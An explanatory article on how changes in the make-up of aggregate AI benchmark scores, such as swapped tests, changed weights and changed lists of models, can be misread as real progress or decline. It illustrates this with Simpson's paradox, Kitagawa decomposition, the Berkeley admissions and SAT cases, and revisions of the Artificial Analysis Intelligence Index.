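# Composition artifacts in aggregate AI capability and safety scores

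## What an aggregate score is made of

An aggregate score is one number computed from many separate results, such as an average over ten tests or a rating based on thousands of votes. Developers, buyers and journalists use these scores to compare AI models and judge how fast the field is moving. In January 2026 the top score on one of the best-known aggregates, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, dropped from 73 to 50, although no model had got worse. The testing firm Artificial Analysis had replaced three older tests with new ones, as The Decoder reported in *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked…*.

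### Benchmarks, suites, leaderboards and raters

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. An evaluation suite is a package of benchmarks run together, and a leaderboard is a public table that ranks models by their results. A rater turns an answer into a mark. It can be a person who votes, a short program that compares the answer with a key, or a large language model (LLM) that grades other models' answers, called an LLM judge.

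*HELM Arabic* (2025), a leaderboard from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, scores each model on seven Arabic-language benchmarks and averages the seven scores. One benchmark consists of school exam questions, another tests safety, and a third, ALRAGE, asks open-ended questions whose answers a language model grades.

An aggregate score's membership is the set of models, tasks and raters that count towards it at a given time, along with their weights. Most problems that can arise in comparing an old score with a new one come from changes in membership.

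### Five kinds of aggregate

The simplest kind of aggregate score is a weighted average, which multiplies each benchmark score by a weight and sums the products, with the weights adding up to one. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 5.0.1 of the index as nine evaluations in four categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general), with each category worth 25%. The weights differ within categories. Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work at a computer's command line, has a 10% weight, so a ten-point gain on it raises the index by one point. The same gain on GDP.pdf, a test of reading long professional documents, raises it by half a point.

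Averages of this sort rest on assumptions that aren't visible in the final number. *AI Cartography* (2026) lists three: each benchmark measures roughly one thing, total scores on different benchmarks are comparable indicators of a smaller set of abilities, and the questions have nothing in common beyond the ability they measure. Where these assumptions fail, a point gained on one benchmark cancels a point lost on another even though the two don't represent equal changes in ability.

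The mean win rate is the share of the other listed models that a model beats, averaged over tasks. With five models and two tasks, a model that beats all four rivals on the first task and one on the second has a mean win rate of (1.00 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.625. The size of each lead doesn't matter, so the mean win rate can combine a task scored as a percentage with one graded from one to ten without adding up unlike scores. Its drawback, as Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, is that the result depends on which models are on the list.

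Arena leaderboards use a Bradley-Terry rating, a strength estimate fitted to wins and losses in paired comparisons. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes the best-known case, a website where visitors see answers from two models and vote for the one they prefer. By January 2024 it had gathered about 243,000 conversations with 50 models. The rating gives each model a positive strength *s* and assumes that

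P(i beats j) = s_i / (s_i + s_j).

A model with strength 3 should therefore beat a model with strength 1 in 3 / (3 + 1) = 75% of votes. The formula also predicts that a third model with strength 6 would beat the first in 67% of votes and the second in 86%. Fitting starts from the recorded votes and looks for the strengths that make them most probable. The predictions depend only on the ratios between strengths, so doubling every strength changes none of them. Whoever publishes the ratings therefore has to set the scale, for instance by fixing one model at 1000.

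*A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) traces the model to Ernst Zermelo in 1929 and to Bradley and Terry, who rediscovered it in 1952. Chess Elo ratings are also based on it. On the usual Elo scale, a 400-point gap means ten-to-one odds, so the three-to-one odds in the example correspond to about 191 points.

Giving each model a single strength is a strong simplification, and it predictably fails for closely related models. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, checked the formula against 1.8 million Arena votes and found that votes between versions of one model were 1.37 times as decisive as it predicts. Near-copies differ in only a few details, so voters choose based on those. The paper's correction hardly changes the leaderboard order, but the uncorrected formula gives the wrong odds between a new version and its predecessor, which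 is the comparison a developer cares about most.

A latent ability estimate comes from solving for each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty at the same time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) does this for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, using a method close to item response theory from educational testing.

The frontier score is the best score any listed model has reached by a given date. A chart of it connects the scores of successive record holders. As long as the tests and scoring stay the same, the line can only rise or stay flat.

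A score of one of these kinds can also be a component of another. The largest knowledge-work component of the Artificial Analysis index, AA-Briefcase, is a rating built largely from paired comparisons. Artificial Analysis converts it by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2000, so a lead of 200 rating points becomes 10 points on the component and, at a weight of 15%, 1.5 points on the index. The firm freezes each model's rating when it adds the model, because otherwise every new model could change the index scores of models already listed.

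### What a composition artifact is

A composition artifact is a change in an aggregate score that results from a change in its components but is misread as a change in what the score is supposed to measure. Replacing tests is ordinary maintenance, and a reader who compares the score of 50 only with other scores from the same version of the index makes no mistake. The artifact appears when someone treats 73 and 50 as part of the same series and concludes that what the index measures has declined.

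A change in an aggregate score has two parts. The within change comes from members whose own results changed, and the mix change comes from members entering, leaving or changing weight. A composition artifact occurs when someone mistakes mix change for within change.

Adding a model to the comparison can change the scores of the models already in it. Suppose a sixth model joins the list of five above and wins both tasks. The model that had a mean win rate of 0.625 now beats four of the five other models on one task and one of five on the other, so its mean win rate drops to 0.5 even though its answers haven't changed.

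An aggregate score can change when the mix of tasks changes. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* drew test sets of 1,000 questions from one large pool in four ways: at random, evenly by subject, and in the subject proportions of two existing evaluations. It repeated this 100 times with 15 open-weight models. On average, the gap between a model's highest and lowest accuracy across the four mixes was 3.39 percentage points in English and 4.95 in Korean. Such shifts can change the order of individual pairs of models while leaving the broad ranking intact. For comparison, the top three models on version 4.0 of the Artificial Analysis index scored 50, 49 and 48.

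Task choice can also change which algorithm ranks first. In continuous control, which includes steering simulated robots, *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) compared a full benchmark suite with subsets of 10 to 15 tasks, a size used in earlier work. In roughly 20–25% of the subsets, a different algorithm came first. The percentage may not carry over to language models, but the mechanism isn't specific to robots.

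The third source of artifacts is the grading method, which can shift a score by less than a point or by more than 40. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in August that an update with newer grader models had moved most models by less than a point on its index, and one, Muse Spark 1.2, by 2.7 points. The update also included a revised dataset, so the graders don't account for all of the change. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) scored Gemma-4 on a cybersecurity test by two automatic methods. Extracting the chosen option from the model's written answer gave 45.7%, while using the probabilities the model assigned to the options gave 86.6%.

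### Noise, contamination, training to the test and saturation

Several other problems make scores hard to trust, and a composition artifact is easy to confuse with them.

Sampling noise is the variation in a score that comes from which questions happen to be on the test. A model that would get 60% of all possible questions right can easily score 55 or 65 on a test of 100. This noise can leave rankings uncertain on a small benchmark. *UnityBench-Mini3D* (2026), which tests language models on building 3D games, resampled its 77 tasks 100,000 times and found a stable leading group but no firm order within it. Adding more questions of the same kind reduces noise but does not reduce a composition artifact, because a model will still score lower on a million harder questions than on a million easy ones.

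Contamination means that test questions were in the training data. A model that has memorised the answers to 200 of 1,000 questions will score well on those 200 whatever its ability. Contamination inflates the model's own result while the membership stays constant, so the error is in the within change.

Training to the test resembles contamination but is milder. The developer uses knowledge of the kind of task without using the test questions themselves, for example by drilling a model on thousands of freshly written multiple-choice questions before a multiple-choice exam. Gordienko and colleagues distinguish this from contamination, and they calculate how many of a benchmark's tasks a developer would have to deliberately train on to top the leaderboard. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 24 reasoning tasks with results for 4,507 models, a typical model would have to train on 13 tasks to rank first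 by average score and on 22 to rank first by mean win rate. The calculation favors the developer by assuming a perfect score on every task trained on. It also shows a trade-off, because the aggregate that was hardest to rig in their tests is one that changes when the list of models changes.

A test is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them. Ho and colleagues give the example of WinoGrande, a common-sense reasoning test that OpenAI's o1 and o3 would probably both ace, although o3 is the stronger model. Saturation gives the publisher of an aggregate a reason to replace the test, and the replacement, rather than the saturation itself, changes the aggregate. This happened in January 2026, when the publisher of the index removed three tests that, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, top models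 had largely mastered.

### The same change can be an artifact or a finding

Artificial Analysis (2026) announced version 4.1 of its index in June and described it as a metric for "assessing model intelligence and tracking AI progress". A change in the index's components can make the score useful for one of these purposes but misleading for the other.

A month later the firm counted six labs with a model above 50 on the index, up from two in early June. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) put the change down to new releases, among them Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 at 57. For the question of how far the field has come, this is real progress, and a buyer in July had strong models from more companies to choose from. It says nothing about whether any given model improved. Claude Opus 4.8, at 56, was as good after Kimi K3's arrival as before it, and one place lower. (The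 count also has to use one version of the index throughout, since version 4.1 came out between the two dates.)

Removing faulty tasks has a similar effect. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) recalculated results on five public benchmarks without the tasks that an audit had flagged. Dropping only the tasks with major faults changed pass rates enough to matter for rankings. The new figures are better for judging how well the models do on sound tasks, but a rise from an old figure to a new one doesn't show that a model has improved, because the set of tasks has changed.

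Sometimes evaluators change the questions behind a score on purpose. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* rebuilt its question set to suit a legal chatbot, and the top model went from Qwen3-Next-80B to the smaller Qwen3-30B, though neither model had changed. The second ranking is still more useful to a law firm choosing between them.

So the membership that has to stay fixed depends on what someone wants to know:

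| Question | What may change | What has to stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Is this version of a model better than the last? | The version under test | Tasks, raters and weights; for win rates and arena ratings, the rivals as well |
| Has the field advanced? | The list of models | Tasks, raters and weights |
| Which model suits a particular job? | The tasks, to match the job | One set of tasks, raters and weights for all candidates |

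Some aggregates cannot measure whether the field as a whole is improving. For example, if there are no ties, the mean win rates of all the models on a list always average one half, however good the models become.

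## Simpson's paradox and the arithmetic of a changing mix

A change in the mix can outweigh an opposite change within the parts, so an aggregate can fall even though every part has risen. This is a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend or difference that holds in every subgroup disappears or reverses in the total. It is named after Edward Simpson, who discussed it in 1951, though Karl Pearson and Udny Yule had described similar effects around 1900.

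The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) describes a real case from early Covid-19 figures. A larger share of known patients died in Italy than in China, but within every age group, a larger share died in China. Italy's patients were older on average, and older patients died more often in both countries.

The same thing can happen to a safety score. In this invented example, a developer tests a model on easy prompts, which ask openly for something harmful, and on hard prompts, which disguise the request. The score is the percentage of safe replies. The new version does better on both kinds of prompt, but the developer has added many hard prompts to the test.

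| Prompts | Old score | Old share of test | New score | New share of test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 98% | 90% | 99% | 50% |
| Hard | 70% | 10% | 80% | 50% |
| All | 95.2% | 100% | 89.5% | 100% |

The old total is 0.9 × 98 + 0.1 × 70 = 95.2, and the new one is 0.5 × 99 + 0.5 × 80 = 89.5. The total fell by 5.7 points even though the model improved in both categories.

A shift toward easier prompts can do more harm, because it can make a worse model look safer. Suppose a model scores 98% on easy prompts and 70% on hard ones, for a total of 84% on a test split evenly between them. Its successor does worse on both, scoring 97% and 65%, but 90% of the prompts in its test are easy, so the total rises to 93.8%.

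### When a reversal is possible

A reversal can occur only if the subgroup shares differ between the two groups being compared. If both versions of a model are tested on the same mix of categories, a version that is better in every category is also better overall. Randomised trials rely on this, because random assignment gives the treated and untreated groups roughly the same make-up.

A reversal also requires the ranges of old and new subgroup scores to overlap. A total always lies between the lowest and highest subgroup scores, so if the lowest new score is above the highest old one, the total must rise whatever the mix. For example, if a model's subgroup scores rise from 60% and 70% to 75% and 90%, its old total can't be above 70% and its new total can't be below 75%. In the safety example, a reversal is possible because the new score on hard prompts (80%) is below the old score on easy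 prompts (98%).

Finally, the mix has to move far enough towards the low-scoring categories. If *e* is the new share of easy prompts, the new total is 80 + 19*e*, which equals the old total of 95.2 when *e* is 0.8. The total therefore falls only if easy prompts make up less than 80% of the new test.

Just above that point, the distortion is milder. With 82% easy prompts, the total rises by 0.38 points, less than the gain on either easy prompts (1 point) or hard ones (10 points). Statisticians call it the amalgamation paradox when the change in the total lies outside the range of the changes in the subgroups. This distortion is easier to miss than a reversal because the total still moves in the right direction.

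Full reversals are rare in random data. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites simulations by Pavlides and Perlman (2009) in which the probability was no more than about 3%, but it adds that the figure depends on the sampling assumptions and that researchers can divide real data in many ways. Revisions of AI tests don't resemble random data. Publishers tend to replace easy tests with hard ones just when models are improving, and that combination produces reversals.

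### Splitting a change into two parts

The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a method in 1955 for comparing the death rates of populations with different age structures. It works for any weighted average. Let *w* be a category's share of the test and *r* the model's score on it, with 0 for the old period and 1 for the new. The category adds w₀r₀ to the old total and w₁r₁ to the new one, and the difference can be rewritten as

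w₁r₁ − w₀r₀ = (r₁ − r₀) × (w₀ + w₁)/2 + (w₁ − w₀) × (r₀ + r₁)/2.

Multiplying out the right-hand side confirms this: the terms with w₀r₁ and w₁r₀ cancel, and the rest add up to the left-hand side. Summing over all categories gives the two parts:

within change = sum of (r₁ − r₀) × (w₀ + w₁)/2

mix change = sum of (w₁ − w₀) × (r₀ + r₁)/2

The within change multiplies each category's improvement by its average share. In the safety example the average shares are 70% and 30%, so the within change is 1 × 0.7 + 10 × 0.3 = +3.7 points. The mix change multiplies each shift in share by the category's average score, which gives −0.4 × 98.5 + 0.4 × 75 = −9.4 points. Together they make −5.7, the whole change in the total. (The two pieces of the mix change, −39.4 and +30, mean little separately, because one category's share can't grow unless another's shrinks.)

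Averaging the old and new values is a convention, and other choices give other splits:

| Shares used for the within change | Scores used for the mix change | Within change | Mix change | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | Average | +3.7 | −9.4 | none |
| Old | New | +1.9 | −7.6 | none |
| New | Old | +5.5 | −11.2 | none |
| Old | Old | +1.9 | −11.2 | +3.6 |

Every row adds up to −5.7. The within change of 1.9 is how much the total would have risen if the test had kept its old mix, and 5.5 is how much higher the new version scores than the old one on the new mix. Both are correct, and they differ because the model improved more on hard prompts than on easy ones, so the improvement looks larger on a test with more hard prompts.

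The last row measures both parts from the old values, which leaves a remainder called the interaction term. It is the sum of (w₁ − w₀) × (r₁ − r₀), here −0.4 × 1 + 0.4 × 10 = +3.6. It is positive because the category that grew also improved most. Kitagawa's averages divide it equally, adding 1.8 points to the within change and 1.8 to the mix change.

Demographers have extended the method. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Standardization and Decomposition of Rates* covers any number of factors and populations, and it warns against confusing decomposition with regression. For example, race may strongly predict poverty even when a change in racial composition explains little of the change in the poverty rate between two years. Similarly, a very hard category has no effect on the mix change if its share stays constant. Vaupel and Canudas-Romo, in *Decomposing demographic change into direct vs. compositional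 components*, prove a version for averages that change continuously over time.

The method has two limits that matter for AI scores. It needs a score for every category in both periods, so a benchmark that has just joined a suite can't enter the calculation until someone runs the old model on it. It also detects a change of mix only between the categories the analyst has chosen. The hard prompts in the example could have been of two equally common kinds, with scores of 60% and 80%. If the developer dropped the harder kind, the score on "hard prompts" would rise from 70% to 80% even though the model had not improved, and the decomposition would count the whole rise as within change.

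### Graduate admissions at Berkeley

The best-known human case is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, which admitted about 44% of 8,442 male applicants and about 35% of 4,321 female applicants for the fall of 1973. Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell (1975), in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions*, calculated that Berkeley admitted 277 fewer women than it would have at equal admission rates.

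Individual departments decided most applications, so the three looked for the departments responsible. Of the 85 they could test, four had admitted significantly fewer women than expected, with a combined shortfall of 26 women. Six had admitted significantly fewer men than expected, with a combined shortfall of 64 men.

The explanation was that women tended to apply to departments that were hard to get into. They made up almost two-thirds of the applicants to English but only 2% of those to mechanical engineering. Bickel and colleagues illustrate the effect with two invented departments. "Machismatics" admits half of the 400 men and half of the 200 women who apply. "Social warfare" admits a third of its 150 male applicants and a third of its 450 female applicants. Each department admits men and women at the same rate, yet the university as a whole admits 45% of the men and 38% of the women.

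To correct for this, they multiplied each department's overall admission rate by the number of women who applied there and added the results. This gave an expected total of about 1,433 women admitted. Berkeley admitted 1,493, or 60 more, a gap that chance alone would produce about three times in a thousand.

*Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions* (Freedman, Pisani and Purves, 1998) reaches a similar result for six majors by standardisation, which applies one set of weights to both groups. Weighting each major by its total number of applicants gives an average admission rate of 39% for men and 43% for women. The strict definition of Simpson's paradox requires the difference to have the same direction in every subgroup. Berkeley, the standard textbook example, doesn't meet that definition because men still had the higher rate in two of the six majors.

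Opposite biases can also cancel out in a corrected total. If machismatics admitted 50 women too few and social warfare admitted 50 too many, the corrected figure for the university would be zero, even though neither department was fair. Gains and losses can also offset each other in a within change, so a gain of 3.7 points could include a serious loss in one category.

### Falling scores on the SAT

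Beaton, Hilton and Schrader (1977), in *Changes in the Verbal Abilities of High School Seniors, College Entrants*…, found that the average verbal score on the SAT, an American college admissions test, fell from 474 in 1960 to 453 in 1972 in their samples. Over the same years, a growing percentage of final-year students took the test. The largest single part of the fall came from changes in who chose to take the test at each level of ability.

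On comparable reading scores, the average for SAT takers fell about twice as far as the average for all final-year students. Both averages fell, so this wasn't a reversal. The mix of all final-year students had also changed, because many weaker students who would have dropped out in 1960 were still in school in 1972. A school that persuades such students to stay can lower its average score by doing so.

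A change in mix that explains a decline in one period may not explain it in the next. *Student Change, Program Change* (Turnbull, 1985) reports that the make-up of the test-taking group seemed to account fairly well for the decline in test scores in the 1960s, but that studies found no comparable shift behind the decline in the 1970s. A later Congressional Budget Office analysis, covered by Education Week (1987), attributed at most a fifth to a quarter of the decline to the ethnic mix of test takers, and at most the same share to family size.

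Brookings' *When average isn't good enough* describes a strict reversal in the mathematics scores of American 17-year-olds. Their average fell by a point between 1992 and 2012, while the averages for white, black and Hispanic students all rose slightly. The share of white students, who had higher average scores, fell from 75% to 57%, while the share of Hispanic students rose from 7% to 22%.

The Cato Institute's *Do Racial Disparities Explain Flat Student Performance* argues that the changing mix of students explains little of the long stagnation in American scores. White students, still the majority, gained only four points each in reading and mathematics and lost six in science. Both points can be true, because correcting for the mix turns a small decline into a gain that is still small.

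### Which figure to believe

Pearl (2013), in *Understanding Simpson's Paradox*, argues that the choice between aggregate and subgroup figures after a reversal depends on what caused the subgroups to differ in size, and that no amount of data in the table can settle it. The subgroup figures are therefore not necessarily the safer choice, even though they are more detailed.

In Simpson's own medical example, the subgroup results are the right ones to use. Half of the treated patients recovered, and so did half of the untreated ones. Yet the treatment group did better within each sex, with recovery rates of 61% against 57% among men and 44% against 40% among women. The overall rates were equal because the treated group contained a larger share of women, who recovered less often with or without the treatment. Sex is a confounder here, meaning that it influences both who gets the treatment and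 who recovers. Since the treatment can't change anyone's sex, the comparison within each sex shows that the treatment helps.

When a treatment itself changes the mix, the total is the right figure for its overall effect, provided nothing else influences both who gets the treatment and the outcome. For example, birth control pills can promote blood clots through a chemical in the blood, but they also prevent pregnancy, which is another cause of clots. Pregnancy is a mediator, a variable through which the treatment has part of its effect. Comparing pill users with non-users separately among pregnant and non-pregnant women would leave out the protection that comes from preventing pregnancy.

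Pearl's general rule, the back-door criterion, is to hold fixed a set of variables that the treatment doesn't affect and that together block every non-causal connection between treatment and outcome. The effect is then the average of the subgroup effects, with the same weights for treated and untreated people. Standardisation does this arithmetic, but the result measures a causal effect only if the analyst has chosen the right variables. Adjusting for more variables doesn't always help. Pearl constructs a case in which the result changes direction with each additional variable.

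He also explains why reversals seem impossible. An action that makes an outcome more likely in every subgroup must also make it more likely overall, provided the action doesn't change the relative sizes of the subgroups. People apply this rule about actions to comparisons where the relative sizes differ.

Some philosophers think Pearl ties the paradox too closely to causation. Dong, Cai and Zhao call it "somewhat ad hoc" to stipulate that only causal cases are genuine. The disagreement is mostly about what makes the paradox paradoxical, and it doesn't change the practical difference between confounders and mediators.

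At Berkeley, the rule gives different answers for different questions. The department figures are the better guide to whether admissions committees treated women fairly. But if the question is whether being a woman lowered someone's chance of a graduate place by any route, holding department fixed would remove some of the effect, because choice of department is part of the route. Bickel and colleagues concluded that upbringing and schooling steered women towards crowded, less well-funded fields.

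The safety example works the same way if the prompts come from real users of a hypothetical AI service. Suppose half of all requests are now hard, up from a tenth. The total of 89.5% then correctly measures how often users receive a safe reply. Out of every million replies, 105,000 are now unsafe, up from 48,000. The team that handles complaints has to plan for the larger number, however much the model has improved.

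Whether the new version caused the fall depends on why the requests changed. If a more capable model attracted people with harder requests, the release caused the shift, and the 5.7-point fall is part of the release's effect. If a competitor closed and its users moved over, the shift would have happened anyway. The fair comparison is then with the old version's score on the new requests, which would have been 0.5 × 98 + 0.5 × 70 = 84%, so the release raised safety by 5.5 points. If the developer wrote a harder test, as in the original example, the 89.5% doesn't describe any group of users.

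### Reversals in AI evaluation

Most of the published AI cases are near-reversals or changes of rank. The closest to a reversal is in *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026), which examines whether training a language model to be fairer in one respect makes it less fair in others. The aggregate results showed no such effect, but when the researchers separated them by context, they found that fairness deteriorated significantly in ambiguous contexts for physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability status.

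The paper calls this Simpson's paradox, but the deterioration it describes occurs only in ambiguous contexts, and a strict reversal would require results to move in the same direction in every type of context. If the model answered the same questions before and after training, each context type's share of the questions also stayed the same, which rules out a strict reversal. A more likely explanation is ordinary averaging, in which losses in one part of a test are offset by gains or diluted by unchanged results elsewhere. This is still a serious problem for anyone relying on the aggregate score.

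Reversals depend partly on large differences between the parts of a test, which are common. *The Flaw of Averages* (2025) measured how evenly models perform across the subdomains of 19 language-model benchmarks. Removing questions from overrepresented subdomains shifted the aggregate scores substantially on benchmarks where performance was uneven, while scores on the more even benchmarks stayed comparatively stable.

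Changes of rank are common too. In *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic*, 29.5% of model pairs swapped places between the science questions and those on art and sports. Each model in such a pair leads in one of the subjects, so this isn't Simpson's paradox. When all models answer the same questions with the same weights, a model that leads in every category also leads in total. That isn't guaranteed for Arena ratings, where different models can face different mixes of prompts, or for comparisons between an old and a new version of a safety suite.

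## Replacing benchmarks inside a composite index

Benchmark churn, the regular replacement of old tests by new ones, is easy to follow in the version history that Artificial Analysis publishes for its Intelligence Index. The firm went through 13 versions between February 2025, when 2.0 came out, and November 2026, when it released 5.0.1. Eight of the twelve updates changed which tests count:

| Version | Date | Came in | Went out |
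|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | August 2025 | IFBench (following instructions), AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | MATH-500, AIME 2024 |
| 2.2 | August 2025 | AA-LCR (reasoning over long texts) | – |
| 3.0 | September 2025 | Terminal-Bench Hard (command-line work), τ²-Bench Telecom (customer service) | – |
| 4.0 | January 2026 | GDPval-AA (office work), AA-Omniscience (factual knowledge), CritPt (research physics) | MMLU-Pro, LiveCodeBench, AIME 2025 |
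| 4.1 | June 2026 | GDPval-AA v2, Terminal-Bench 2.1, τ³-Bench Banking | The older versions of these three, IFBench |
| 4.2 | September 2026 | AA-Briefcase (long office projects), GDP.pdf (long documents) | GPQA Diamond (science questions) |
| 4.3 | September 2026 | Terminal-Bench 4.0, AutomationBench-AA (business software) | Terminal-Bench 2.1, τ³-Bench Banking |
| 5.0 | October 2026 | FrontierCode 2.0 (coding), Terminal-Bench-Science, HLE-Diamond, a harder CritPt | GDPval-AA, SciCode, AA-LCR, Humanity's Last Exam, the older CritPt |

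The remaining four patched things like grader models and how ratings were fitted. By version 5.0, the firm had dropped six of version 4.0's ten tests and revised the other four, in under ten months. Weights also changed: GDPval-AA had the largest in June, at 20%, but it counted for only 10% in September and no longer counted after late October.

Several benchmarks were removed because they were saturated. IFBench no longer separated the leading models well enough, and GPQA Diamond was later dropped for the same reason. Many of the additions are agent tasks, in which a model works through a long job with tools instead of answering a single question. Artificial Analysis also wanted more private tests, because developers can't train a model on questions they haven't seen. It doubled the share of the index based on held-out material to 40% in version 4.2 (Artificial Analysis, 2026), and that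 share rose to 45% in 4.3 and 60% in 5.0.

These updates make the index less stable. In September the firm said it had held back changes to keep the index stable through several big launches, but that the field was now moving too fast to wait.

The top score tends to climb between revisions and drop at them. It was about 50 in January and 60 at the end of April. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported 63 in August, yet the best score on version 4.3 in September was 53, and on version 5.0 in October it was 58. Joining that 58 to the 73 from before January would give a fall of 15 points in a year of rapid progress. (With version 5.0 the firm launched a separate Progress Index for following capability over time.)

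### GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 in June 2026

A revision can also change the gap between two models' scores. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) reported late-April scores on version 4.0 of 60 for OpenAI's closed model GPT-5.5 and 54 for Moonshot AI's open-weights model Kimi K2.6. In mid-June, Artificial Analysis listed them at 55 and 43 on version 4.1. The gap had doubled from 6 points to 12 in seven weeks, although neither model had changed.

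Rounding can't account for the increase in the gap. The true gap could be anywhere from 5 to 7 points in April and from 11 to 13 in June, so it grew by at least 4 points. Measurement error is also small. When version 4.0 came out, VentureBeat reported that the firm puts the index's 95% confidence interval at less than ±1%.

| Model | Developer | Weights | Version 4.0 | Version 4.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
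| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | Closed | 60 | 55 | −5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Google | Closed | 57 | 46 | −11 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot AI | Open | 54 | 43 | −11 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | Xiaomi | Open | 54 | 42 | −12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | Open | 52 | 44 | −8 |

Google's closed Gemini model lost as many points as Kimi, so the gap between them stayed at 3 points. Anyone who had picked Gemini to represent closed models would have concluded that open models were keeping pace. The revision mostly separated GPT-5.5 from the other models, widening its lead over Gemini from 3 points to 9. MiMo V2.5 Pro's score kept falling, and by version 4.3 of the index it was 26, less than half its April score.

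The gap between GPT-5.5 and Kimi could have widened because the new weights happen to favour what GPT-5.5 is good at, or because the harder tests revealed a real difference that the saturated tests could not.

There is some evidence that the weights mattered. Version 4.1 raised the weight of the agent-task category from 25% to 34% and cut the general category from 25% to 18%. GPT-5.5 was already strong on agent tasks. In April, Artificial Analysis (2026) rated it about 470 points above Gemini 3.1 Pro on GDPval-AA. Two months later, the revised GDPval-AA became the test with the most weight in the index.

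Saturation in IFBench, which the firm removed for that reason, probably hid little of the gap between GPT-5.5 and Kimi. IFBench belonged to the general category, which made up 25% of the index. AA-Omniscience took up half of that, so IFBench had a weight of at most 12.5%. If the two models had tied on IFBench, removing it and redistributing its weight proportionally would have widened a 6-point gap to at most 6 / 0.875 = 6.9 points.

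Terminal-Bench Hard was still far from saturated. In April, GPT-5.5 scored 61% on it, while the three best open models scored 43–46%. The gap on agent tasks was already visible in the separate benchmark results, but averaging had diluted it in the composite score.

To settle the matter, an analyst would need both models' scores on every test in both versions. The calculation would start by applying the new weights to the old tests, and any growth in the gap at that step would come from the weights. Swapping in the new tests one at a time would then show how much each of them adds. (The order of the steps affects the split, for the same reason that Kitagawa's method has an interaction term.)

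A bigger gap on a new test would still need explaining. If a ceiling on the old test had hidden the difference, Kimi should already have trailed by more on that test's hardest questions than on its easy ones. Version 4.1 also raised the limit on GDPval-AA from 100 turns to 250 and removed the cap on tokens in Terminal-Bench. Both changes help models that make good use of long runs. Running the new tasks under the old limits would show how much of the gap comes from the looser limits.

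It would also help to know whether the difference lies in general ability or in something specific to a few tests. *AI Cartography* separated the two statistically for more than 4,000 models on another leaderboard. Its estimate of the benefit of a larger model had a reliability of only 0.53 in raw scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, because the benefit varied so much with the benchmark and other circumstances. For general ability, the reliability was 0.97. A shortfall in general ability should therefore persist whichever tests the firm chooses, while one confined to banking customer service would have disappeared when that test left the index in September.

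Results from later versions are mixed. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, 3 points behind Claude Fable 5 and 2 behind GPT-5.6 Sol on version 4.1. On version 4.3, Kimi K3 was 6 points behind Fable 5 but only 3 behind Sol.

### The wider gap in version 5.0

In October the gap between open and closed models jumped again. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro (whose weights Moonshot had not yet released), was 12 points behind the leader on version 5.0, compared with 3 points on version 4.3. Among models scored on both versions, GPT-6 Astra rose from 53 to 57 while the open GLM-5.3 fell from 44 to 32, whereas harder tests alone would have lowered both scores.

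The gap between GPT-6 Astra and GLM-5.3 grew from 9 points to 25 partly because version 5.0 spreads scores out more in general. Many models have an effort setting, which controls how much work they put into a task, and the firm tests them at several levels. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gained 20 points between its lowest and highest setting on version 4.3 and 29 on version 5.0. GPT-6.1 Sol's gain doubled from 10 to 20. Stretching by the same factors would have widened the gap between Astra and GLM-5.3 to somewhere between 13 and 18 points, so it accounts for only part of the increase.

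The larger share of private tests could also be a cause, since developers of open models might have trained more heavily for public ones, but the detailed results don't fit this explanation well. The gap is widest on HLE-Diamond, where Claude Opus 5.5 leads Kimi K3.1 Pro by 68% to 37%, and on Terminal-Bench-Science, where GPT-6 Astra leads Kimi K3.1 Pro by 63% to 34%. Both tests are in the public 40% of the index. Terminal-Bench-Science was new to the index, so developers had less time to prepare for it, but HLE-Diamond refines an exam that had been in the index since at least January. Kimi K3.1 Pro also beats every closed model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which is public too.

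Comparisons over a longer period require rescoring older models on the new version of the index. In April the firm noted that the best open model trailed the best closed one by 6 points, down from about 13 a year earlier (22 against 35). The 13-point gap comes from version 4.0 and June's 12-point gap from version 4.1, so their similarity isn't evidence that open models have hardly caught up.

Such scores are often missing. Raschka (2026), who maintains an online gallery of language models, keeps scores from versions 4.3.2 and 5.0 of the Artificial Analysis index in separate fields so that nobody mixes them up. A week after version 5.0 came out, 87 models in the gallery had a page at Artificial Analysis, but only 15 had a total score on the new version.

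### Lags measured in months

Measuring the gap in time avoids some of these problems. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) takes each open model that beat all earlier open ones and finds the first closed model that scored at least as high on the index. The lag is the time between their release dates. On version 4.1 of the index, GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4, which came out 3.4 months earlier. The longest lag was 9.8 months, for DeepSeek V3, and the shortest was 2.2 months, for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

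Scores affect the lag only through how they rank the models. Suppose closed models A, B and C come out in January, April and July with scores of 40, 50 and 60, and an open model scores 52 in August. C is the first closed model to reach 52, so the lag is one month. A harder suite that halves every score doesn't change the lag, because 26 still lies between 25 and 30. Nor does any other rescaling that keeps the models in the same order. But if a new suite puts the open model slightly below B, B becomes the first closed model to match it, and the lag becomes four months.

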